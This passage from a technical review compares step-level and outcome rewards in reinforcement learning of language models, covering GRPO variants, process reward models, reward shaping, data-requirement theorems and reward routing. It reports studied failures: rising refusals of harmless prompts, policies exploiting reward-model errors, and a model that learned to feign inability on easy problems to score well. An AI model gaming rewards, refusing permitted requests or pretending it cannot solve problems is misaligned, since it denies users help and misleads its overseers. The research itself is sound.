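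The harmless prompts did not reliably prevent over-refusal. With Jev's probability as the reward, Qwen's refusals of risky-looking harmless prompts rose from 17.9 percent to 47.8 and 76.9 percent. Every run penalized refusals on the 60 percent of prompts that were not harmful, so no run shows how much worse over-refusal would have been without those prompts.

Answers also became shorter. On general instructions, Llama's average answer length fell from 444 tokens to 183 and 283 in the two runs with Jev's probability, and Qwen's fell from 432 to 171 and 221. A likely reason is that a short answer is not a refusal and so earns full reward.

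Adding a helpfulness score on harmless prompts partly reversed this. Llama's answers then averaged 316 and 307 tokens, and Qwen's 301 and 297. An AI judge preferred the trained Llama's answers over the original model's in 59.4 and 53.2 percent of comparisons, up from 22.7 and 34.1 percent without the helpfulness score. Qwen also improved but stayed below 50 percent. All these rewards scored whole responses, so rewarding helpfulness worked without any step-level feedback.

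### Do step-level rewards preserve variety?

The evidence is mixed, partly because the experiments change different things. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) trains a 7-billion-parameter coding model to analyse data. A process reward model runs code to check each step and scores it 1 if it is correct, 0.5 if it contains a recoverable error, and 0 otherwise. Entropy was about 0.18 with these scores and 0.12 with an outcome reward alone. Only the step scores raised the chance of success in three attempts.

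But the method averages the step scores into one number and combines it with the outcome reward, so every token in a response gets the same advantage. The result therefore supports scoring responses in more detail, though it isn't evidence for assigning rewards to particular steps.

Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, found the opposite with a similar combination. When they added average step scores to the outcome reward in mathematics, entropy quickly fell toward zero and answers became long and repetitive. They attribute this to the process reward model misjudging unfamiliar responses, an error the policy learns to exploit. They avoided the problem by using the same scores only to choose which responses to train on.

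Wu, Liang and colleagues (2025) vary feedback within a response in *Self-Guided Process Reward Optimization with Redefined Step-wise Advantage for Process Reinforcement Learning*. They compute a running score from how the policy's token probabilities differ from the reference model's, and compare it with other responses' scores at the same position. Entropy stayed high, and average accuracy reached 36.6 percent, compared with 32.3 percent for GRPO. Entropy collapsed under PRIME, an older method that also rewards individual tokens but normalizes all the rewards together.

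Dense feedback alone did not keep training stable, and the way it was calculated also mattered. Three versions of the new method were compared, all with token-level feedback. The full method was still at 40 percent accuracy at step 596. With the same-position comparison removed, accuracy had fallen to 11 percent by step 412. With the running score also removed, it had fallen to 11 percent by step 160.

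*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) provides clearer evidence for process rewards. With Q-learning, which estimates the value of each possible next step, process rewards kept outputs varied, while outcome rewards drove accuracy almost to zero. This result may not hold for GRPO, which works differently from Q-learning.

Step-level feedback can also help a model find a rare solution. On one competition problem, Clay and colleagues raised the success rate from 4 to 92 percent by giving credit for intermediate results, while an outcome reward reached only 10 percent. This doesn't show that step-level feedback helps a model keep several different solutions.

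*RSPO* (2026) shows both a benefit and a danger in a simulated online shop. It uses dense rewards during training but always finishes on outcome rewards. Over three stages of training, its count of repeated situations fell from 917 to 623, while GRPO's rose from 1,011 to 1,167. When a model trained on the dense reward alone, its success rate rose and then fell, even as the dense reward kept climbing. *PRPO* (2026) also reports early collapse with process rewards alone and suggests that fluctuating step scores give conflicting signals. A heavily weighted dense reward can even raise entropy while accuracy falls, as Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*

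Changing only which tokens a reward trains can remove a degenerate solution. For the majority-vote reward, *Don't Peek at the Answer* argues that leaving the final answer's tokens out of the update prevents the model from learning to give every question the same answer. The reward then trains only the reasoning tokens, though each response still gets a single score.

Each of these experiments rewards a single goal, such as a correct answer or a completed purchase. With safety as a second goal, step-level rewards would discourage blanket refusal only if they scored refusals of harmless requests lower than good answers. An outcome reward can also do this.

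## What step-level rewards change when there is only one objective

With only one objective, no goals conflict, so any benefit of step-level rewards must come from better information about that objective. This information can make each update less noisy or provide a signal where the outcome reward gives none.

### Noise in a ten-step response

Suppose a response has ten steps whose rewards are independent, each with a variance of 1. The outcome reward is the sum of the ten, so it has a variance of 10. If training uses this total as the reward for every step, only a tenth of that variance comes from the step itself.

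A step can't affect rewards that came before it, so training can ignore those rewards when scoring the step, as *DeepSeekMath* does. The variance is then 10 for the first step, 9 for the second, and so on down to 1 for the last. If training used the exact advantage of each step, the variance would be 1 for every step.

| What the update for each step uses | Average variance | Part due to the step itself |
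|---|---|---|
| The total reward | 10 | 1 |
| Rewards from this step onward | 5.5 | 1 |
| The exact advantage of this step | 1 | 1 |

All three give the same update on average, because the unrelated rewards cancel out over many responses. But the update from a single response can be misleading. Suppose rewards are normally distributed and one step's reward is one standard deviation above its average. The other nine steps have a combined standard deviation of 3, so the total is still below average 37 percent of the time, and in those cases training discourages a good step. Averaging over about ten times as many responses reduces the noise to roughly the level of exact step advantages.

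This limits how much reducing noise can help with conflicting objectives. The covariance law predicts the average update, which is the same in all three rows. If that update makes an objective worse, reducing noise makes the objective decline more consistently.

In longer tasks, the final reward is a noisier signal about each step. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment, cites a software-engineering setup in which agents took about 64 turns on average. If those turns were independent and equally variable, each would account for less than 2 percent of the variance in the outcome. Real turns are neither, since an early mistake affects every turn after it and a few decisions may determine the outcome.

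### Where step rewards come from

For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues paid people to label steps in 75,000 solutions to mathematics problems as positive, negative or neutral, which produced about 800,000 labels. The researchers trained a process reward model on the labels up to the first mistake in each solution. The model scores a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step is correct, so a solution with ten steps at 95 percent each scores about 0.60.

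The experiment tested how well reward models select answers and involved no reinforcement learning. A fixed model wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, and a reward model trained on step-level labels picked one solution per problem. Its picks were correct 78.2 percent of the time, which beat both majority voting and a reward model trained on final results. The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so the researchers repeated the comparison with smaller models trained on identical solutions, using the large reward model in place of human labellers. Step-level labels again produced the better reward model.

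A reward model that is good at selecting answers won't necessarily work well in training. The model that wrote the solutions wasn't trained on the scores, so it couldn't learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes the way the policy did in Ye and colleagues' experiment.

To estimate a step's advantage, a model can finish the response several times from just before the step and several times from just after it. The change in the share of successes is the estimate. This method needs only a way to check final results, but it takes extra compute and is noisy. With eight continuations from each point and a true chance of success of one half at both, the estimated change has a standard error of 0.25.

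A learned critic predicts the chance of success directly, which takes less computation once the critic is trained. Zhang treats critics, process reward models and AI judges as proxies until researchers have checked them against real continuations or interventions. Records of text, actions and outcomes may not be enough for this check. In Zhang's example, the same records could come from a world where an action helps or one where it hurts, because they omit a hidden state that determined the action.

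A learner can also infer step rewards from the total score of each response. Suppose responses with steps A and B score 3, those with B and C score 5, and those with A and C score 4. The only step rewards that add up to these totals are 1 for A, 2 for B and 3 for C. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) turns this into a general procedure. It splits the data in half, uses the first half to find the step rewards whose sums best match the totals, and assigns those rewards to the steps in the second half. Any method that needs step rewards can then train on the second half. But if A and B always appeared together, the learner could infer only their sum, and it could badly misjudge a policy that used A alone.

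### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Adding step rewards can change which policy is best. If a model earns 0.1 for every correct intermediate statement, it can raise its score by writing more of them. *Potential-based shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, avoids this. It gives every partial response *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, and rewards a step from *s* to *s′* for the change:

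$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

The discount factor γ is 1 if later rewards count in full. In that case, each intermediate potential enters the sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the ends remain:

$$\sum_{t} F(s_t,s_{t+1})=\Phi(s_{\text{end}})-\Phi(s_{\text{start}})$$

All responses to a prompt start from the same potential, so if every finished response has a potential of 0, shaping adds the same constant to all of them. For example, a response whose potential goes 0.2, 0.5, 0.4, 0.9 and then 0 earns +0.3, −0.1, +0.5 and −0.9, a total of −0.2. One that goes 0.2, 0.6, 0.1 and then 0 earns +0.4, −0.5 and −0.1, also −0.2. Shaping therefore doesn't change the ranking of policies, and the constant cancels in the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty.

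The guarantee depends on counting the whole sum. If a method credits each step only with its own *F*, the potential has to equal the current policy's true chance of success at each step and the actual result at the end. *F* is then the exact advantage. A poor estimate of the potential can point the update in the wrong direction.

In *SHAPE*, Ai, Shan and colleagues (2026) apply shaping to mathematics and break the guarantee to encourage shorter reasoning. They reduce γ from 1 to as little as 0.9 for long segments. A segment that raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.8 earns 0.30 at γ = 1 but only 0.22 at γ = 0.9. They prove that correct solutions still earn more than incorrect ones.

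On three models, the method achieved average accuracy 2.6 to 3.8 points higher than GRPO and used 23 to 32 percent fewer tokens. It also gives more credit to tokens where the model was uncertain, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of step-level feedback.

Ai and colleagues also identify a flaw in an earlier method, MRT, which rewards each segment for the gap between the final result and the chance of success at the segment's start. Suppose two correct responses have three segments each. The chances of success at the start of each segment are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 in the first response, and 0.5, 0.1 and 0.5 in the second. The bonuses add up to 1.5 for the first and 1.9 for the second, so the model gets more reward for getting stuck and recovering. Potential-based shaping subtracts 0.4 for the setback and adds 0.4 for the recovery, so the two cancel out.

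### Progress or a high chance of success?

The cancellation also explains why rewarding progress is safer than rewarding a high chance of success. Suppose a model can choose a familiar approach, which works 60 percent of the time whatever the model does next, or a harder approach, which always works if the second step is right. The model currently gets that step right 10 percent of the time and chooses each approach equally often, so its overall chance of success is 35 percent.

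| Approach | Chance after step 1 | Chance after step 2 | Sum of chances | Sum of changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.20 | +0.25 |
| Harder, with the right second step | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.10 | +0.65 |

Rewarding the chance of success at each step favours the familiar approach. If changes in that chance are rewarded instead, the harder approach comes out ahead by 0.40, exactly the difference in true success rates.

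Jia and colleagues prove that if the step reward is the advantage function of any fixed policy, the best policy is the same as under the original reward, because the two expected totals differ only by a constant. This guarantee does not hold when the step reward is the chance of success itself, known as the Q-function. They construct a case in which maximizing the Q-function loses at least a third of the highest possible reward, and point out that developers often train language models on approximate Q-functions.

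The harder approach is still hard to learn when progress is rewarded. Its first step lowers the current model's chance of success from 35 to 10 percent, so crediting each step with its own advantage makes the model less likely to take that step at first. An outcome reward has the same effect on average. The harder approach becomes the better choice only when the model gets the second step right more than 60 percent of the time.

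### How much data outcome rewards need

Jia and colleagues' main theorem compares the two kinds of reward by the amount of data they need. The learner has *n* responses from an earlier policy, each with a total score, and infers step rewards as described above. With these, its estimate of a new policy's expected reward is off by at most a constant times

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}$$

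Here *H* is the number of steps, |ℛ| is the number of candidate reward functions, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. The number of responses needed for a given accuracy grows with *H*³ rather than exponentially. Outcome data are therefore no harder to learn from than step data, up to polynomial factors in *H*.

The remaining term, *C*, measures *coverage*. It is the largest ratio, across all situations and actions, of how often the new policy takes an action in a situation to how often the data contain that action there. Suppose a task has ten steps with two options each, the data contain random choices, and the new policy always takes the first option. Each of its choices appears in half the data, so *C* is 2, but its complete sequence appears in only one of every 1,024 responses. The conventional view was that outcome labels require coverage of complete sequences, which would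 be a much stricter coverage requirement than the one for step labels.

The proof is difficult because the inferred rewards could be too high for one step and too low for the next and still add up to the right total. But if the future depends only on the current situation, the same early steps will appear in the data with different later ones, and the errors can't cancel in every combination.

In a language model, however, the current situation is usually the entire text so far, so two different beginnings never lead to the same situation. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that coverage then essentially means coverage of complete sequences, of which the example has 1,024. The usual guarantees for step rewards need the same coverage, so outcome rewards are still no worse off, but both guarantees become weak.

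Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, calculate more exactly how much data learning from totals requires. With step rewards between 0 and 1 and good coverage, it takes on the order of *H*⁴/ε² responses to come within ε of the best policy, and no algorithm can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. The known minimum for step rewards is on the order of *H*³/ε². The worst case for outcome rewards therefore requires at most about *H* times as many responses as the worst case for step rewards.

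Those results assume that the outcome is the sum of the step rewards. Ren and Xie also study tasks that succeed only if every step does, which is a better model of a proof that a single error would ruin. With two options per step, one in 2<sup>*H*</sup> random responses succeeds, or about one in a million for 20 steps. Ren and Xie prove that learning from outcomes can require on the order of 2<sup>*H*</sup> responses even when step-level coverage is good. Labels on each step would reveal the right choices after a handful of responses.

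These theorems count the data needed by a learner that can search through all candidate rewards and policies. They don't cover GRPO or show whether gradient-based training would find the same solution. GRPO doesn't infer step rewards, so it has all the noise of the ten-step example. Jia and colleagues suggest that any performance gap in practice probably comes from limitations of the algorithms. Step rewards may therefore make training easier even when the outcomes contain enough information.

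### Learning while collecting new data

Jia and colleagues' theorem for outcome labels also covers only fixed datasets, whereas reinforcement learning usually generates new responses during training. Earlier work had shown that such online learning is possible with only one piece of feedback per attempt. *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (Efroni, Merlis and Mannor, 2020) used a total score. *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* (Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2021) used a good-or-bad label, under the assumption that the labels follow a particular kind of statistical model.

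Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) prove a more general result in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*. If a single distribution of data could cover everything the candidate policies might do, their bound for outcome rewards is within a factor of about *H* of the bound for a standard algorithm with step rewards. Their method estimates rewards and plans exploration together. Doing these separately can fail permanently, because a wrong reward estimate may keep the learner from collecting the data that would correct it.

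The method requires an optimization that is impractical in general. A simpler version works when every action has a fixed result, as when a language model adds a token to its text.

Without this kind of coverage, learning from outcome rewards can take many more attempts than learning from step rewards. Chen, Jia and colleagues construct two-step problems with *d*-dimensional reward functions in which the number of attempts needed grows roughly with *d*² under step rewards but exponentially in *d* under outcome rewards.

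### When success is rare

Step rewards can help most when a model rarely succeeds, because most groups of responses then contain no success to learn from. Clay and colleagues' experiment on one competition problem also shows how much the starting success rate matters. Their step-level reward gave increasing credit for reaching each of five intermediate results. They also prepared two versions of the model, one trained toward the correct answer and the other trained away from it.

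| Starting model | Success before | With outcome reward | With credit for intermediate results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained toward the answer | 26.6% | 85.9% | 86.7% |
| Unmodified | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| Trained away from the answer | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When the model already succeeded about a quarter of the time, the two rewards worked equally well. The model trained away from the answer learned to reach more of the intermediate results, but it never gave the right answer. The researchers chose the intermediate results from a known solution, which developers often can't do for open-ended tasks.

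In a second task, the model had to reproduce a film quotation. Rewarding near matches raised a small model's success rate from 0.5 percent to nearly 50 percent, while rewarding exact matches raised it to 10 percent. The improvement came without rewarding individual steps. However, a model that already produced the quotation fairly often did better with the exact-match reward, probably because the other reward gave too much credit for near misses.

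Step rewards based on the model's own chance of success can't help by themselves when the model fails from every point it reaches, because all sampled continuations fail and every estimated advantage is zero. A critic trained on the same outcomes learns to predict failure everywhere. Human labels and known intermediate results can still distinguish better attempts from worse ones, because they contain information that the outcomes lack.

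### Crediting the pivotal parts of long tasks

Scoring every step of a long task takes a lot of computation, and many steps may not matter. PROVER, a method introduced in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026), scores only one segment in some of the successful attempts. It applies to groups in which some, but fewer than half, of the attempts succeed. An AI judge compares one success with the failures and selects up to four consecutive turns that may explain the difference.

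The method then restores the task to its state just before those turns and lets the current model finish it eight times, and does the same from the state just after them. If two of the eight attempts succeed from the earlier state and six from the later one, the estimated advantage is the difference in success rates, 0.5. The method adds this to the GRPO advantage of the tokens in that segment. The judge selects the turns to test but doesn't set the amount of credit.

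Jung and colleagues trained two small Qwen3.5 models on household tasks in a text game, online shopping and questions that require searching. These are the average scores:

| Method | Where extra credit goes | 2B model | 4B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Nowhere | 54.1 | 60.1 |
| GRPO with extra attempts | Nowhere | 53.6 | 59.8 |
| SPO-chain | All segments, from continuations | 50.5 | 60.6 |
| CriticSearch | All actions, from an AI judge | 54.3 | 62.3 |
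| PROVER | One chosen segment, from continuations | 59.4 | 64.4 |

Extra attempts alone didn't help, so the gain is not just due to more sampling. More feedback alone wasn't enough either, since SPO-chain scores far more segments than PROVER but did worse on average with both models. Choosing the segment at random gave the 4B model an average of 59.7, about the same as under GRPO, so the choice of segment matters. Each score is an average over three evaluation runs, which don't show how much the results would vary if the training were repeated.

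PROVER adds credit only when the estimate is positive, so chance errors add up in one direction. If a segment has no effect and the model succeeds half the time from both before and after it, eight continuations from each point will give a positive estimate 40 percent of the time. In the search task, 19.5 percent of randomly chosen segments received credit, some probably by chance. With the standard judge, 62.5 percent of segments received credit.

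Kumar, Wu and Suley (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask*, avoid sampling continuations by training a critic on final results. Their method, CARL, splits each attempt into steps where the model calls a tool, summarizes the tool's output or gives its answer. Suppose the critic estimates a 40 percent chance of success at the start, 70 percent after a search and 30 percent after the summary, and the final answer is wrong. The search gets +0.3 for raising the estimate, even though the attempt failed, while the summary gets −0.4 and the answer −0.3.

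On three sets of search questions, CARL beat the best other reinforcement learning method by an average of 6.7 percentage points with a 7-billion-parameter model and 9.6 points with a 3-billion-parameter model. The other methods included PPO with a critic that estimates values at every token. PPO's feedback was therefore denser than CARL's, but with the smaller model PPO scored 24.8, slightly below GRPO's 25.8. Assigning credit at meaningful boundaries seems to have worked better than assigning it at every token, although some of the gain may come from CARL replacing raw search results with the model's own summary.

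The quality of the critic mattered too, since the larger model's accuracy on one set of questions was about nine points lower when the critic wasn't trained beforehand. Like PROVER, CARL judges every segment by whether the whole task succeeds, so neither gives different parts of a response different goals.

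## Giving each part of a response its own reward

When the parts of a response serve different goals, training can give each part a different reward. *Reward routing* does this by applying each objective's advantage only to the tokens of the segment it is used to evaluate. For example, Kim and Kumar's step-level method scores the reasoning for exploration and the answer for safety.

### Two responses that cancel out

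Suppose an agent's response consists of a tool call and a summary, and each earns a reward of 0 or 1. The model samples two responses. Response A has a good call and a bad summary, so it scores (1, 0). Response B scores (0, 1). The table shows the advantages under four methods:

| Method | A's call | A's summary | B's call | B's summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add, then normalize (GRPO) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
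| Normalize separately, then add (GDPO) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Normalize separately, then add from each segment onward | 0 | −0.71 | 0 | +0.71 |
| Routing | +0.71 | −0.71 | −0.71 | +0.71 |

GRPO and GDPO give no signal here, for the reasons explained earlier. The third method, which is the usual way of using step rewards, helps the summaries but not the calls, because each call still gets the summary's score as well as its own. Only routing gives every segment a signal, and it does this by changing where the scores apply, using the same two scores per response as GDPO.

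More generally, suppose two segment rewards have the same variance σ² and a correlation of ρ. The covariance of one of them with their sum is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(r_1,\,r_1+r_2)=\sigma^2+\rho\,\sigma^2=(1+\rho)\,\sigma^2$$

With routing, a segment trains only on its own reward, and the covariance is σ². Training on the sum of the rewards reduces the covariance to half of σ² at ρ = −0.5, a tenth at ρ = −0.9 and zero at ρ = −1. GRPO's division by the standard deviation offsets some of this reduction, because the sum also varies less when the rewards are negatively correlated. When the rewards are positively correlated, summing them strengthens the signal.

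Whether the cancellation is a fault depends on its cause. If the two segments don't affect each other, a pair like A and B arises by chance. A pair in which one response scores (1, 1) and the other (0, 0) is then equally likely, and GDPO gives each segment 1.41 in the first response and -1.41 in the second. Averaged over both kinds of pair, a good segment gets 0.71, the same as with routing, so routing only reduces noise. But if good calls tend to make good summaries harder to write, the two scores really are negatively correlated. A and B are then equally good by the developer's total, and an advantage of zero is correct.

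### What routing leaves out

Write *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub> for the two segments. The first reward depends only on *X*<sub>1</sub>, while the second can depend on both. The gradient of the expected total is

$$\nabla J=\mathbb E\big[(r_1+r_2)\,\nabla\log\pi(X_1)\big]+\mathbb E\big[(r_1+r_2)\,\nabla\log\pi(X_2\mid X_1)\big]$$

Dropping *r*<sub>1</sub> from the second term adds no bias, because earlier rewards cancel out of a segment's average update. Dropping *r*<sub>2</sub> from the first term can add bias, because the first segment may affect the second segment's reward, and the update then ignores that effect.

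A *factored policy gradient* splits a decision into parts and gives each part only the rewards it can influence. The average update stays correct as long as the list of influences is complete. Routing also drops later rewards that a segment does influence.

Suppose an agent can search broadly or narrowly. A broad search scores 1.0 and a narrow one 0.8. The broad search returns so much text that the best summary of it scores only 0.2, compared with 0.9 after the narrow search. The totals are 1.2 and 1.7, so the narrow search is better overall. With routing, the search tokens get only the search score, so training favors the broad search.

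Training then resembles a game in which each segment has its own payoff. If the segments had separate parameters θ<sub>1</sub> and θ<sub>2</sub>, the updates would follow ∂*J*<sub>1</sub>/∂θ<sub>1</sub> and ∂*J*<sub>2</sub>/∂θ<sub>2</sub>, where *J*<sub>1</sub> and *J*<sub>2</sub> are the two expected rewards. These could be the derivatives of a single function only if their cross-derivatives matched. But *J*<sub>1</sub> doesn't depend on θ<sub>2</sub>, so its cross-derivative is zero, while the cross-derivative of *J*<sub>2</sub> is generally nonzero, so routed training has no overall score that it reliably improves.

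This game is still less likely to cycle than the one between a policy and a multiplier, because the first segment can converge independently of the second, and the second can then adapt to it. That no longer holds if the judge scoring the first segment is also given the second. A language model also generates both segments with the same parameters, so an update to one changes the other.

### Dense rewards that judge the same text

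*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) combined dense feedback with several reward models before GRPO existed. Its method, Fine-Grained RLHF, trains with PPO.

Their first experiment had a single objective, to make GPT-2's writing less toxic. A classifier scored toxicity from 0 to 1. One version gave a single reward at the end, based on the whole text. The other gave a reward after each sentence, based on how much that sentence changed the toxicity of the text so far. The intermediate scores cancel, as in potential-based shaping, so both versions rank complete texts in the same order.

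The researchers sampled four texts per prompt and recorded the highest toxicity score. That score averaged 0.192 before training, 0.130 with the whole-text reward and 0.081 with sentence rewards. Sentence rewards also produced more fluent text. The comparison is unusually clean evidence that dense feedback can speed up training, but it covers only one objective and texts of at most 48 tokens.

The second experiment trained a model to answer questions from supplied passages, with three reward models:

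- relevance, scored for each part of a sentence;
- factual accuracy, scored for each sentence;
- completeness, scored once for the whole answer.

Each score is multiplied by a weight and added as a reward at the last token of the text it applies to, and PPO trains on the combined rewards. The feedback is dense and covers several objectives, but a token's advantage includes later rewards of every kind, so each objective's reward isn't limited to the relevant part of the response.

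Human reviewers preferred this model's answers to those of a model trained on overall preferences in 30.5 percent of cases and rated them worse in 24.5 percent. The answers also contained fewer irrelevant passages and factual errors. Some of the improvement may come from better reward models rather than denser feedback. The completeness reward model was right on 70.9 percent of test pairs, compared with 57.2 percent for the overall-preference reward model.

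The objectives still competed. Relevance rose for about 250 steps and then declined, while completeness fell and then rose. When Wu and colleagues removed the relevance reward, answers grew from 102 to 179 tokens because the model copied heavily from the passages. Halving the relevance weight from 0.4 to 0.2 raised the share of sentences judged factual from 76 to 86 percent but lowered the share of relevant text from 64 to 43 percent. Routing could not have separated these objectives, because all three are scored on the same text.

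### Solving a problem and judging the solution

When a model is asked to solve a problem and then state its confidence, the two parts of its response have different goals. In *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards*, Pavlenko, Golubev and colleagues (2026) give the solution a reward *c* of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not, and give the stated confidence *q*, a number from 0 to 1, a reward of −(*q* − *c*)². The confidence reward, based on the Brier score, is highest on average when *q* equals the true chance of being correct.

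Using the same group average as the baseline for every confidence reward is misleading, because a correct solution and a wrong one leave the model in different situations. The ideal baseline is the average reward over many confidence statements written after the same solution, but sampling these for every response takes a lot of compute. The *outcome-conditioned baseline* instead averages the confidence rewards of the correct and incorrect responses in the group separately.

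Suppose four responses have these results:

| Solution | Confidence | Reward | Advantage, group mean | Advantage, outcome-conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.9 | −0.01 | +0.115 | +0.04 |
| Correct | 0.7 | −0.09 | +0.035 | −0.04 |
| Wrong | 0.6 | −0.36 | −0.235 | −0.16 |
| Wrong | 0.2 | −0.04 | +0.085 | +0.16 |

When the baseline is the group mean, a confidence of 0.7 in a correct solution gets a positive advantage, partly because a wrong solution in the group lowered the mean. The outcome-conditioned baseline compares it only with the other correct solution, which had a better confidence score.

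The baseline is an unbiased estimate of the ideal one if correctness is the only feature of a solution that affects the expected confidence reward. Pavlenko and colleagues tested the baseline on 100 problems by sampling 32 confidence statements after each fixed solution. The outcome-conditioned baseline gave advantages closer to the reference values from these samples than the group mean did. However, if only one response in a group is correct, its baseline is its own reward, so its confidence advantage is zero.

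The main comparison is with RLCR, an earlier method that adds the two rewards and applies the total to every token. The table shows accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, with calibration error in brackets. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, so lower is better.

| Model | RLCR | Routing, outcome-conditioned | Routing, group mean |
|---|---|---|---|
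| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 68.7% (0.059) | 67.9% (0.030) | 66.4% (0.069) |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 75.0% (0.043) | 75.1% (0.032) | 72.7% (0.020) |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 78.6% (0.031) | 77.3% (0.040) | 76.6% (0.032) |

Routing with the outcome-conditioned baseline roughly matched RLCR. It clearly improved calibration on the smallest model, but not on the 7B-Instruct model. On harder AIME problems, RLCR gave better calibration on one 7B model and routing did on the other. A well-designed sum of rewards can therefore do about as well as routing.

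The choice of baseline matters more on some tests. On grade-school problems, the 7B-Instruct model reached 89.1 percent accuracy with the outcome-conditioned baseline and 82.4 percent with the group mean. The solution tokens had the same reward and baseline in both versions, so the difference may come from noisy confidence updates that affected the solutions through shared parameters. Chance differences between training runs could also contribute, since the reported margins of error cover only the evaluation.

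### A reward that favoured giving up

Pavlenko and colleagues also tried a different confidence reward, the log-likelihood:

$$c\log q+(1-c)\log(1-q)$$

Like the Brier score, this reward is highest on average when confidence equals the true chance of being correct. But when trained on the sum of this reward and the correctness reward, the model often learned to give up. In one example, it called an ordinary algebra problem unfamiliar, answered that it could not determine the result, and reported a confidence of 0.001.

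The arithmetic shows why. Suppose the model has a chance *p* of solving a problem and always reports its confidence accurately. With the Brier score, its expected total is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*², which is never negative. With the log-likelihood, it is

$$p+p\log p+(1-p)\log(1-p)$$

The expected reward for an honest attempt is positive only when *p* is above about 0.65. At *p* = 0.5, for example, an honest attempt earns −0.19 on average. A refusal is certain to be wrong, so with a confidence of 0.001 it earns almost exactly zero. Refusing therefore has the higher expected reward on any problem that the model solves less than about two-thirds of the time.

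Routing prevents this because the solution segment gets only the correctness reward, so refusing doesn't increase its reward. The 7B-Base model trained with the routed log-likelihood reached 76.7 percent on MATH500 after 1,024 steps and remained well calibrated. It learned more slowly than the model trained with the Brier score, which reached 75.1 percent after 512 steps.

Ignoring a later reward was useful here because a refusal makes calibration easier, and no developer wants the model to pursue calibration that way. Developers could also reduce or remove this incentive without routing. In the same calculation, multiplying the log-likelihood by 0.2 would lower the threshold for attempting a problem from 65 percent to about 2 percent, and using the Brier score would remove the threshold.

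### Tool calls and summaries

An agent can use tools badly and still write a good summary. *SLCA-GRPO* (Zhan, Liu et al., 2026) gives an example in which a user asks for a comparison of two stock prices. The reference solution requests both prices in parallel, but the model looks up company information it doesn't need and then requests the prices one at a time. Its tool use scores 0.65 and its correct summary scores 1.0, for a total of 1.65. A response with perfect tool use and a summary that scored 0.5 would total only 1.5, so GRPO would reinforce the wasteful calls.

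SLCA-GRPO scores the agent's tool calls by comparing them with reference calls, and uses an AI judge to rate its summary. It normalizes the two rewards separately and applies each one to the part of the response it scores.

Zhan and colleagues argue that routing reduces noise. For a given series of tool calls, the summary reward is an average value *R̄*<sub>sum</sub> plus random variation ξ from how the model happens to write the summary. Leaving normalization aside, the tool tokens' update is proportional to

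$$(R_{\text{tool}}+\bar R_{\text{sum}}+\xi)\,\nabla\log\pi(\text{tool tokens})$$

Routing leaves only *R*<sub>tool</sub>. This removes the noise ξ, but also *R̄*<sub>sum</sub>, the real effect of the tool calls on the summary. The proof covers only the part of the variance caused by ξ, so the total variance may not fall. An accurate critic could remove ξ and keep *R̄*<sub>sum</sub>.

The comparison with GRPO used the same rewards and data, and three training runs per method. Toucan contains tasks like those in training, BFCL tests calls to unfamiliar tools, and τ²-Bench simulates customer service in which the user can also act.

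| Model | Toucan | BFCL | τ²-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +2.35 | +0.40 | +1.09 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +2.53 | +1.36 | +9.15 |
| Qwen3-8B | +2.05 | +3.35 | +10.03 |

These gains are in percentage points. The τ²-Bench results are the most informative, because success on Toucan means a tool reward of at least 0.9, and the tool reward is what routing optimizes most directly.

The gradients for the tool and summary tokens were nearly orthogonal throughout training, with a cosine similarity between −0.03 and 0.08. Zhan and colleagues conclude that the trouble comes from giving tokens the wrong advantage, not from the two segments' gradients opposing each other. They measured the similarity only on the 3B model, where the τ²-Bench gain was smallest. Near-zero similarity is also common between unrelated directions in a space with billions of dimensions, so the result doesn't rule out interference.

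Steadier gradients don't explain the gains either. Routing reduced the variation in gradient size by 25.0 percent on the 3B model, 13.1 percent on the 7B model and 2.5 percent on the 8B model, but the τ²-Bench gains were smallest on the 3B model and largest on the 8B model.

A further experiment on the 7B model separates normalization from routing, which most comparisons change together.

| Reward on tool tokens | Reward on summary tokens | Toucan | BFCL | τ²-Bench |
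|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both, normalized together | Both, normalized together | 76.6% | 68.4% | 31.9% |
| Both, normalized separately | Both, normalized separately | 78.3% | 69.3% | 37.4% |
| Both, normalized separately | Summary only | 77.2% | 68.7% | 34.0% |
| Tool only | Both, normalized separately | 79.0% | 69.8% | 41.4% |
| Tool only | Summary only | 79.1% | 69.8% | 41.0% |

On τ²-Bench, separate normalization accounts for about 5.5 points of the 9.15-point gain, and routing accounts for the other 3.6. Part of the gain from separate normalization may come from larger updates, since the researchers did not rescale the sums.

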